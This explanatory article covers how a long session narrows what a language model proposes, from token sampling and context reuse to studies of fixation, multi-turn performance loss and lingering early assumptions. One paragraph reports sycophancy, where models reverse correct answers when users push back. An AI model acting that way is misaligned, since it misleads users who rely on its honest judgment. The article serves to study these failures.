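# How a long session narrows the solutions a language model considers

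## How earlier text shapes what a language model writes next

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next, adding one, and repeating. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many programmers' coding assistants. A model's context is all the text it receives when it produces its next piece of text: the instructions, the user's messages, the results that software tools return, and the model's own earlier replies. A turn is one message from the user or a tool, or one reply from the model, and a session is one continuous run of turns that share a growing context.

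Because earlier replies are part of the context, they influence later ones. This is usually useful. When a user asks for a shorter version of a letter, for example, the longer version has to be in the context. But earlier replies can also keep a model on the first interpretation or approach it happened to take, so that it doesn't suggest alternatives it would have suggested if the user had asked the same question in a new session.

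In an invented example, a company asks a coding assistant why some customers intermittently fail to log in. The assistant guesses that their login tokens, the temporary credentials a server issues when someone signs in, have expired. (These are unrelated to the tokens of text described below.) It spends several turns reading the code that issues the credentials, adding log messages and tidying the renewal function. None of this produces evidence for or against the guess. The true cause is that one server keeps an outdated copy of the account records, known as a stale cache, and turns away customers whose details have changed. Nobody has looked into another possibility, that the clocks on two servers show different times.

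### From a context to the next word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) gives "apple" as a single token and splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able". Developers fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. Liu describes the model as a function that takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Training adjusts the numbers inside this function, called parameters, to improve its predictions. During a session, the parameters stay the same and only the input changes.

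According to *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026), a language model first scores every token in the vocabulary based on the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then picks one token. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the usual ways of picking. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Top-k sampling limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities together pass a chosen threshold.

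A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick a less probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower values concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens, until at 0 the top token is always chosen, and very high values make all tokens nearly equally likely. Suppose the login assistant has just written "The most likely cause is", and each possible cause is a single token, with expired login tokens at 50%, a stale cache at 30% and disagreeing clocks at 20%. A temperature of 0.5 would raise expired tokens to about 66%, and a temperature of 2 would lower them to about 42%. The ranking stays the same at any temperature. Developers do not have this control with some current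 models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells them to leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026), in *TSLM*, write it in the standard form:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the context when the reply begins, y is the reply, and yₜ is its t-th token. The vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one token given the context and all the earlier tokens of the reply, so the model's own words become input as soon as it writes them. Once the assistant has written "expired", that word is to the right of the bar along with everything the user typed, and "cache" has become a very unlikely continuation.

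A model that writes one token after another can explore alternatives, although Kim and his co-authors list "linear commitment to single paths" among the limitations of this way of writing. The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any text, including text that backtracks and tries something else. Their results depended heavily on training. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four given numbers into 24 by arithmetic. A version trained only on finished solutions solved 17% of the puzzles. Another, trained to write out the whole search, including dead ends, in a single context, solved 47%. Their own method, in which the model lists several branches and then develops each in a separate context, solved 100%.

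### The whole exchange comes back at every turn

A language model does not remember a conversation between requests. OpenAI describes each text request to its models as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a conversation has to send the earlier messages again. OpenAI can also store the history on its own servers, but it still bills all the earlier tokens as input on every request. According to Anthropic's developer page *Context windows*, Claude's input at each turn is likewise all the previous history plus the new message, and the reply then becomes part of the next input.

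By the time this history reaches the model it is one long string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", with special markers to show where the user's words and the model's words begin. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the model's reply, the model may go on writing the user's message instead. Developers can also write the first words of a reply themselves and have the model carry on from there, a technique named prefilling. With many models it works well, because nothing in the formula requires that y₁ to yₜ₋₁ came from the model. (Claude Fable 5.2 rejects such requests.)

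The context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one request, including its output. For Claude Fable 5.2, it is a million tokens. When a session approaches the limit, the software may drop the oldest messages or replace a long history with a summary, which is called compaction. Until then, the software usually adds to the history without changing what is already there. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex works this way because starting each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one lets the company reuse computation it has already done. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million tokens of input it has already processed and stored. There is therefore a financial reason to leave an early wrong guess in the context, whether or not doing so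 improves the answers.

### Attention, examples and reasoning traces

A guess from the first turn can affect a much later prediction through a mechanism called attention, which compares the current position with the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and combines their information according to those weights. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* counts n² pairs for n tokens because every token can attend to every other. A model that writes from left to right can use only earlier tokens, which leaves about half of those pairs, or some 50 million in a session of 10,000 tokens. The calculation has no built-in label that separates established facts from the model's own speculation. Speaker markers show who wrote a line, but the model must have learned any further distinction between fact and guess in training.

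Models also pick up patterns from the context without any change to their parameters. If a prompt contains three customer complaints, each followed by a one-word category, and then a fourth complaint, the model will usually supply a one-word category. *Context Engineering*, an online primer, traces this set-up to Brown and colleagues' *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and Anthropic still advises developers to include a few varied examples in their prompts. The model's earlier replies can also act as examples, even if nobody intended them to. After six replies about expired login tokens, the context contains six examples of a reply in that session.

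Most of the strongest models now write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes how Claude uses the trace to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the approaches that fail. This directly addresses the worry about settling too early, since a model without a trace has to get everything right in one pass. But the trace consists of tokens like any other output, so the formula applies to it too, and earlier reasoning becomes input for later reasoning. Users see a summary of the trace at most. The trace can also remain in the context after the reply is finished. Anthropic removes old traces from the history on its earlier models, but keeps them by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and on Claude Fable 5. In the login case, one of these newer models would have in its context both what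 it told the user about expired tokens and all the reasoning behind it.

### Agents and harnesses

The login assistant opens files, runs commands and reads the results, which makes it an agent. An agent is a model that works in a loop of choosing actions, using tools and reading what comes back. The model itself can only produce text. When it writes a request to run a command, the ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the command and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Liu writes this as agent = model + harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

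When a session has followed a wrong idea, the harness matters because it controls what the model receives. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as including control over what enters the context, which tools the model may call, and when the work may stop. A harness can therefore remove an old guess from the context, or start a second model on the same problem with an empty history, without any retraining. It can also make the problem worse. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message. If the model chose those calls to investigate expired login tokens, the context fills with files and log lines about them, and all of that text affects the next prediction before the user can object.

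### The login case in numbers

This case and its figures are invented. In a new session, the model proposes expired login tokens as the cause 50% of the time, a stale cache 30% and disagreeing clocks 20%. Late in the session, it proposes expired tokens 90% of the time, the cache 6% and the clocks 4%. The turns in between produced no evidence for or against any of these causes, so the change comes from the course the session took, which makes it a case of path dependence.

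Suppose the model makes five attempts, each in a new context that holds the task but not the earlier exchange. The probability that at least one attempt includes an alternative to expired tokens is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If the late session is instead copied five times and each copy produces its own next reply, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It would take 33 late attempts to match the 97% that five fresh ones give. The true cause, the stale cache, turns up at least once in 83% of fresh sets of five and in 27% of late ones. These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which five requests in a row within the same session would not be, because each reply joins the context of the next.

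A higher temperature recovers only part of the lost variety. At a temperature of 2, the late figure for expired tokens falls from 90% to about 68%, still well above the original 50%, and the setting also makes every other choice in the reply more random, including the code. Greedy decoding would hide the difference between early and late replies. Expired tokens are the most likely answer both early and late, so the model would name them every time, even in a fresh session.

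The model can still produce the alternatives, although they have become unlikely. Its parameters have not changed, and if someone deletes the intervening turns, the probabilities return to 50, 30 and 20. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, show a real exchange with the same structure. A user asked for code that groups data with UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and three turns later asked for t-SNE, another method for the same purpose. With its earlier reply in the context, the model copied a setting for measuring distance from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, where it caused a bug. Without that reply, the same model wrote the t-SNE code correctly.

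## What path dependence is and what resembles it

Path dependence occurs when the route a session took changes the model's later output, even though the task-relevant information is the same. To test for it, a researcher prepares two contexts that contain the same facts about the task but have different histories, collects many answers from each, and compares how often each answer appears. One answer from each context is not enough, because sampling is random.

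### Two contexts with the same facts

In the login example, expired tokens, a stale cache and disagreeing clocks went from 50%, 30% and 20% in a fresh session to 90%, 6% and 4% late on. A standard measure of the gap between two distributions, the total variation distance, adds up the absolute differences and halves the sum:

½ (|90 − 50| + |6 − 30| + |4 − 20|) = 40 percentage points

The session has therefore moved 40 percentage points of probability from the two neglected causes to expired tokens. The distance would be zero if the route had made no difference.

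Researchers usually vary the route in one of two ways. Some change the order in which the model receives the facts. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two Gemini 2.5 models succeeded less often when an ambiguous request came before its clarification than when the clarification came first. Other researchers keep or remove the model's own earlier attempts, as Huang and colleagues did with the plotting code.

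Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, made the second comparison by giving OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, puzzles whose solutions they knew in full. Each puzzle assigns five items to five places under rules such as "E1 is not in V2". The puzzles in this test had two or four valid solutions, and the model was told that any of them was acceptable. Hou and Tang left one of the model's earlier answers in the conversation, asked again, and compared the responses with those from a fresh conversation. When the earlier answer was the one that greedy decoding produces, its share of the responses rose by 15.1 percentage points. When it was a different valid answer, its share rose by 33.0 points, perhaps because a less common answer has more room to rise.

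The earlier answer changed which solution the model preferred, but not its ability to find the others. When Hou and Tang added facts that left only one of the other solutions possible, the presence of the earlier answer changed the model's success at producing it by less than one point. Without those facts, every solution was valid, so the preference did no harm. Path dependence is not an error in itself, but it can lead to one, as it did when a setting from the UMAP code broke the t-SNE code.

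Task-relevant information includes test results and corrections from the user, but not the model's guesses, because a guess adds no fact about the task. Intermediate work is harder to classify. If an earlier reply contains a correct calculation, a model starting fresh has to redo it and may get it wrong, so the original session and the fresh one can produce different answers even if the model isn't biased toward its first approach. A careful comparison therefore includes a short note of any established results in the fresh session.

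### Long contexts and forgotten facts

Models also get worse simply because the input is long, which many developers call "context rot". The software developer Willison (2025) traced the name to a Hacker News comment, whose writer saw Gemini 2.5 start to decline at around 100,000 tokens. The writer also blamed "distractions and dead ends", so the name originally covered the content of a session as well as its length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) uses it for length. The company tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a search database that helps developers keep inputs short.

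A researcher can separate length from path dependence by replacing the model's earlier attempts with unrelated text of the same length. If the login assistant then goes back to naming expired tokens 50% of the time, the content of the attempts caused the shift. If its answers stay just as poor, length is the likelier cause. The direction of the change also helps tell the two apart, because length alone should make answers less accurate or more erratic, and there is no obvious reason for it to favour the cause the assistant guessed first. Later experiments edit histories this way to separate length from the effect of a model's own errors.

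Forgetting is a different failure from path dependence. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the relevant evidence is missing from what the model effectively uses, or is present while the model still works from an interpretation that the evidence contradicts. A simple check is to repeat the fact just before the model replies. For example, a user may have already said that only customers who recently changed their address are affected. If repeating this makes the assistant turn to the stale cache, it had probably lost track of the fact. If the assistant acknowledges the fact and keeps editing the token code, forgetting is a poor explanation.

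An experiment in *Lost with a Map* (2026) shows that when a new value replaces an old one and both remain in the conversation, both can affect a model's answer. In each conversation, a value changed partway through. The researchers hid the original mention of either the old or the new value and measured how much this changed the model's probability of giving one value relative to the other. At the turn of the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no statistically detectable difference. The method tracks only the original mentions, so it misses any influence through copies of the values in later turns.

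### Users' opinions, debate and reading

Language models often defer to users, a tendency called sycophancy. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) describes it as moving towards views the user has stated and reversing correct answers when challenged. In one respect this is the opposite of path dependence on the model's own attempts, which leads a model to keep its earlier answer. The two are easy to confuse when the user shares the model's first guess. Suppose the company's engineer had written "I'm fairly sure it's the tokens" in the second turn. To find out how much that sentence mattered, a researcher could put it in a fresh session without the assistant's replies, and could also delete it from the long session while keeping the replies.

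Discussion and reading can shift a model's answers a long way. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and then asked the question again. When the task was a debate, two models from different developers that had started with opposing views argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about requests that one would answer and the other refuse. GPT-5's stated beliefs, measured by having it choose between two opposing statements, shifted by 54.7%. On a scale of agreement from 0 to 100, it moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side. The shift in stated beliefs was 44.4% for DeepSeek V3.1, 24.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 24.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. When the other model was told to persuade GPT-5 with facts and data, GPT-5's shift rose to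 72.7%.

Reading had smaller effects. After long political texts, Grok 4's stated beliefs shifted by 27.2% and GPT-5's by 13.5%. When GPT-5 did its own web research on the same topics, its beliefs shifted by only 1.7%, possibly because research agents collect short excerpts instead of whole books. The researchers also tested actions that implied a position, such as approving or denying an applicant at a border checkpoint, and GPT-5's actions shifted by 40.6% after debate.

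These figures show that answers can change a great deal over a session, but the design does not separate the possible causes. A debate adds new arguments, the model's own statements and thousands of tokens together. Some of the arguments may have been good, in which case changing position was reasonable. Geng and colleagues describe no control session of equal length on a neutral subject, and none in which they simply asked the question twice. The second omission matters because answers vary by chance. If a model chose one of two statements 70% of the time in every fresh session, two independent sessions would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) without any debate.

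To find out what caused the shifts after reading, the researchers tried hiding up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each political question and asking again. The shifts did not consistently shrink, so they attributed the effect to the broader framing of the text. But they chose the sentences by similarity in meaning to the question, and a passage can be evidence on a question without resembling it. A cleaner test of what causes the shifts would give a fresh copy of the model the debate's arguments as a plain document, without the replies of the model that took part, and compare the two models' answers.

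### Fixation, and answers that are narrow from the start

Psychologists have long studied a similar narrowing in people. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments, published in 1942, people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. They could solve a series of problems by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the middle jar once and the smallest jar twice. People who had learned this method kept using it when a much shorter one would do. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for example, they would calculate 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 although 23 − 3 is enough. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, or mental set.

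*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related term, fixation, for the way exposure to wrong answers impedes creative problem-solving. Fixation also affects how people generate ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) cites experiments in which product developers who had seen examples of existing products came up with fewer and less novel ideas. In another experiment it cites, people borrowed from examples even after being told not to.

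Attempts to find the same effects in models have had mixed results. Alavi Naeini and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 494 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups and some clues misleadingly fit more than one group. The model did much worse than expert human players, and adding solved examples to the prompt did not help. However, the misleading clues are part of each puzzle, so they would be present in a new session too. The study shows that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was distracted by such clues, but not whether its own earlier attempts held it back.

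*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to the water-jar experiment. It used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where a shortcut is to cancel the 7s, and sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which need the full calculation. A mental set should make models worse or slower at the shortcut sums after a run of the longer ones. Mostly this did not happen. GPT-4o's accuracy on the shortcut sums rose from two in six to four in six after the longer sums, and when it wrote out its reasoning it got four in six either way. The researchers still saw signs of a mental set, because written reasoning took three steps where people usually need one. That is weak evidence, since the models took three steps whether or not the longer sums came first. There were also only six sums of each kind, so one more correct answer changes the score by 17 percentage points.

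A model may also give a narrow set of answers for a simpler reason, which is that it gives the same few in every new conversation. Hou and Tang asked six downloadable models for solutions to their puzzles 32 times each, in separate conversations. On the puzzles with six valid solutions, the favourite's share of the valid answers was 28 to 47 percentage points higher than random choice would produce. Different models often had the same favourite, which tended to be the solution a methodical solver would reach first by starting with the item that has the fewest possible places. When clues singled out a rarer solution, the models almost always gave it, whether or not the conversation contained an earlier answer. In such a case the alternatives are missing from the first turn, and starting again would produce the same favourite.

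Deng and colleagues measured both kinds of narrowness. They had 99 people and 99 GPT-4o sessions each propose ten fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. They sorted every idea by industry, psychological need and type of product, using 28 categories in all. The first ideas of ten people covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions with gpt-5.6-sol, a newer OpenAI model. Within a session, people and GPT-4o each added about one new category per idea, out of a possible three. Deng and colleagues call this slow growth "fixation".

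Showing path dependence requires comparing a session with fresh starts, so slow growth within the session is not enough. Their figures allow a rough comparison. The first idea in a session always covers three categories and each later idea adds about one, so ten ideas cover roughly 12. Ten first ideas from separate GPT-4o sessions cover fewer than nine. Seeing its own earlier ideas therefore seems to have made GPT-4o's list more varied than ten fresh starts, presumably because the model avoided repeating itself. People showed the opposite pattern, as ten ideas from one person covered about 12 categories and ten ideas from different people covered 14. Starting fresh helps only if fresh starts are more varied than a single session, and for GPT-4o they were not.

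### Settling and being right

Commitment is the point after which a model's later steps stay with one interpretation or approach, whether right or wrong. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for a sign of commitment inside the model. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require facts from several documents. At the fourth step of every run, they recorded the hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that the model computes before producing its next token. They then calculated how similar the hidden states were across the ten runs of each question.

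Where the hidden states were more alike, the runs also varied less in their number of steps. The correlation was r = −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the variation between questions. Two other models showed the same pattern. Much of the correlation arose because runs that had retrieved the same documents had similar hidden states and behaved similarly. The overlap in retrieved text predicted behaviour much better (r = −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for this overlap, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. On the harder half of the questions, there was no correlation between hidden-state similarity and variation in the number of steps (r = −0.02).

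The measure also failed to distinguish correct answers from consistently wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.90 on the 62 questions that the agent nearly always answered correctly and 0.93 on 21 questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Checking whether several runs of an agent agree has the same weakness.

Mehta and Datta then tried to induce commitment. After the third step, they added an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing or, for comparison, neutral text of the same length. The number of steps varied 28% less with the instruction than with the neutral text. It varied 15% less than with no addition, but the latter difference was not statistically reliable. Greater consistency did not make the agent more accurate. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with neither.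 The researchers advise against using the instruction as a general practice because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

Their method also misses a form of commitment that matters for long sessions. Suppose five login sessions keep blaming expired tokens and five keep blaming the stale cache, each because of its own first guess. Every session is committed, yet a comparison across all ten would show a lot of variation. Similarity between runs shows only that they converged, which can happen because the evidence points that way, and path dependence can just as well make runs differ.

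### Dropping an option after a failed test

A session should narrow the options when it turns up evidence against some of them. Suppose the login assistant looks up the credentials that the servers rejected and finds that all of them were valid for at least another hour. That rules out expired tokens, and the assistant now gives 60% to the stale cache and 40% to the clocks. Its answers have moved 50 points from the original fresh start, more than in the path-dependent session. But the two contexts no longer contain the same information, so the session should be compared with a fresh start that has the task and a one-line note about the credentials. If that fresh start also gives 60% and 40%, the evidence caused the narrowing and the assistant was right to drop expired tokens.

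The case is harder if the test was bad. Suppose the assistant tries to switch off the cache to see whether the failures stop, but changes the settings on the wrong server. Customers still can't log in, and the assistant writes that it has ruled out the cache. If a test this poor would leave the failures in place 80% of the time even when the cache was to blame, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a stale cache should fall only from 30% to about 26%. A sound test, which would leave them in place just 5% of the time, would lower it to about 2%.

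A researcher can start a fresh session with a note describing the exact change the assistant made and what happened afterwards. If the model still names the cache about a quarter of the time in the fresh session but hardly ever does in the long one, the difference is path dependence. If it dismisses the cache in both, it is misjudging the test regardless of the session's history, which is an ordinary reasoning error. The comparison works only if the note records what the assistant did and observed. A note that says "cache ruled out" would present the mistake as a fact and lead the model away from the true cause in both sessions.

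## Early assumptions that survive later corrections

People seldom put everything a model needs into their first message. They read the reply and add details over the next few turns. The model often guesses the missing details and writes a complete answer instead of asking about them first. When a later message contradicts a guess, the model should work out the answer again from everything the user has said. If it edits the old answer instead, parts that depended on the guess can remain.

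A school arithmetic problem shows the difference. Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is when he will have 60. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split this problem into five messages, which in slightly different words are:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
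2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours to have 60. Suppose a model answers after the fourth message. It has to assume that nothing melts, and gets 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours. The fifth message contradicts this assumption. A model that starts the calculation again gets 5 hours. A model that patches its answer might reason that 24 snowballs melt during the 3 hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This patched answer, invented for illustration, is still wrong because it ignores the snowballs that melt during the extra time.

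### One message or several

Laban and colleagues split about 600 instructions in this way and compared three conditions. In the first, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the second, it received all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. In the third, it received at most one piece per turn from another model, GPT-4o-mini, which played the user. GPT-4o-mini had all the pieces, chose the one that best fitted the conversation, and reworded it lightly. The model under test got no warning that more details would follow.

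The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software functions, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest at the time. They ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

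Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time. The average drop was 39% of the score for the original instruction. When the pieces came together in a list, the models kept 95.1% of that score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how much the drop varied between tasks:

| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
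| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Function calls | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Mathematics | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The result for the list shows that splitting the instructions lost little information. The researchers had partly ensured this by discarding instructions if putting the pieces in a list lowered the score by more than 20% in trial runs. Length is unlikely to explain the drop either. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note that every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens of context, and most needed fewer than 8,000. They also point out that the scoring favoured the turn-by-turn condition, because a model could answer after every message and its best attempt counted.

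Spreading a task over several turns does not always hurt performance. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence documents from German, with two new sentences per turn, neither model's translations got worse. Each new sentence can be translated without revising the earlier ones, whereas in the snowball problem, learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole calculation.

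ICLR (2026) named the paper one of its outstanding papers. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, from February 2026, describes a retest on newer models in which the average loss was 33%, down from 39%. Some of these models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

### Good runs and bad runs

An average can fall because a model can no longer solve some problems at all, or because it now solves them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues took the ten scores S that a model got on an instruction in one condition and calculated

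aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

and then averaged each measure over all the instructions. Aptitude describes a model's good runs, and unreliability describes the distance between its good runs and its bad ones. Between the original instructions and the turn-by-turn condition, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's aptitude went from 83 to 71, while its score at the 10th percentile went from 70 to 20.

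These figures can make the loss of ability look smaller than it was. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs, its aptitude is 100 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves the problem in only six of ten runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. The small fall in aptitude therefore means that most problems remained solvable in at least a few runs. Path dependence would produce this result, because the model can still find the right answer, but whether it does depends on how the conversation began.

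Reducing randomness in the model's choice of words did not help much in the turn-by-turn condition. Setting the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 with the original instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 turn by turn, where GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. Part of the remaining variation came from the simulated user, but unreliability stayed at around 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Models can still vary slightly at this setting, and the researchers suggest that a single different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

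Splitting an instruction across two messages was enough to make GPT-4o much less reliable. The researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, with one piece per message. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 with the whole instruction in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. However, all of these instructions had enough detail to fill eight messages, while a typical instruction in the main experiment had three to five pieces. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why so much of the increase appeared at two pieces. Unreliability might increase less when a simpler request is split in two.

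### Four explanations from the conversation logs

Laban and colleagues looked through the conversations for reasons and identified four.

Models answer too early. In code and mathematics, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models did better with a late first answer than with a very early one. On the other four tasks, models mostly answered from the first turn, so early and late answers couldn't be compared. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of waiting, because each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly. If the researchers measured progress against the turns that actually took place, a correct first answer would always fall on the last turn and count as late, even if it came after two messages.

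Models also rely too much on their earlier answers. The evidence is that their answers grew longer. In three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, a model's first answer was about as long as an answer to the original instruction, and each later attempt was longer. The final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the original instructions. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model received everything at once. Models adding code for each new requirement and seldom removing code based on a wrong guess would explain this growth. Of the four findings, this is the closest to patching, though length alone does not show which lines came from a guess.

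Models also neglect the middle of a conversation. In the summarising task, new documents arrived at each turn, and the model cited the ones it used. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% to documents from the second and third. This looks more like forgetting than commitment to early assumptions, which suggests that the 39% drop has more than one cause.

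The last explanation is that long replies contain more assumptions. For each model and instruction, the researchers ranked the ten conversations by the average length of the model's replies. On five of the six tasks, all but function calls, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. Harder instructions can't explain this pattern, because the ranking compared runs of the same instruction. However, a conversation that is going badly could also lead to longer replies. The extra assumptions in long replies might also explain why the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, since their replies were a third longer.

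All four findings are correlations. A more direct way to test the influence of earlier answers is to delete them. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) does this with six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting a model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages raised the accuracy of the final answer in all six models, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. The earlier replies therefore caused some of the drop in accuracy, but not all of it, because even without them the models scored lower than when they received everything in one message.

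### A clarification that comes too late

Lin and colleagues at Meta studied what remains of an early assumption after the user explicitly corrects it. In their main example, a user asks for help with a memo for tomorrow's "review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a product launch failed. The assistant adds causes and remedies, but the memo still plays down the failure and leaves the technical details vague. The researchers call these traces of the first assumption "old-hypothesis contamination".

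They describe the ideal response with Bayes' rule:

p(z | D, c) ∝ p(c | z, D) · p(z | D)

Here z is one reading of the request, D is the conversation so far and c is the clarification. Someone who meant a board meeting would be very unlikely to say that the memo was for a postmortem, so p(c | z, D) is close to zero for the board meeting reading. The probability of that reading should then drop to almost zero, however likely it seemed before. The researchers argue that models behave as if the old reading kept some of its probability. They infer this from the finished text and did not measure probabilities inside the models.

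The researchers tested whether the order of an ambiguous request and its clarification matters, using 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, along with smaller hand-written sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%. Both models did best when they received the complete request from the start, with Pro succeeding on 54.2% of tasks and Flash on 62.3%.

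Pro followed the user's explicit constraints almost equally often in both orders, 74.2% and 74.1% of the time. It seems to have met the individual requirements but missed what the user wanted overall. Flash's rate fell from 75.7% to 71.8%.

The order effect has other possible explanations. One is recency bias, the tendency of models to give more weight to whatever comes last. If this simply favoured the latest message, it should have helped when the clarification came second. But a model might also do better when the last message is the request itself, because a clarification on its own invites a small change to the previous reply. The researchers say they cannot rule out recency or other sensitivity to order. Also, if old readings caused the whole effect, contamination should have risen consistently when the ambiguous message came first, and it did not. Better evidence for their explanation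 comes from a small test in which telling the model to discard earlier assumptions removed the measured contamination.

### Why code suffers most

When the ambiguity came first, the models succeeded on 69.3% of writing tasks, 37.5% of planning tasks and 24.4% of coding tasks. The average contamination score, where 0 means no trace of the old reading, was 0.125 for writing, 0.141 for planning and 0.256 for coding.

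Lin and colleagues explain this by the structure of code. In a memo, the user can often fix the tone by changing a few sentences. In a program, an early assumption affects how functions receive their input, how the program stores its data and in what order it does things, and other parts depend on all of these. Suppose a user asks for a function that finds a customer's order, and the model assumes that each customer has only one. It writes a function that returns a single order, and the code for invoices and refunds then expects a single order too. If the user later says that customers can have several, changing the search alone will leave the other code wrong. (This example is invented.)

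The success rates only weakly support this explanation, since the coding tasks may just have been harder. To show that coding is especially vulnerable to early ambiguity, one would have to compare the two orders within each type of task. The contamination scores are more relevant because they measure traces of the old reading rather than overall success.

The researchers also compared how often models acknowledged a correction with how often they acted on it:

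| Task type | Acknowledged | Revised the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% |
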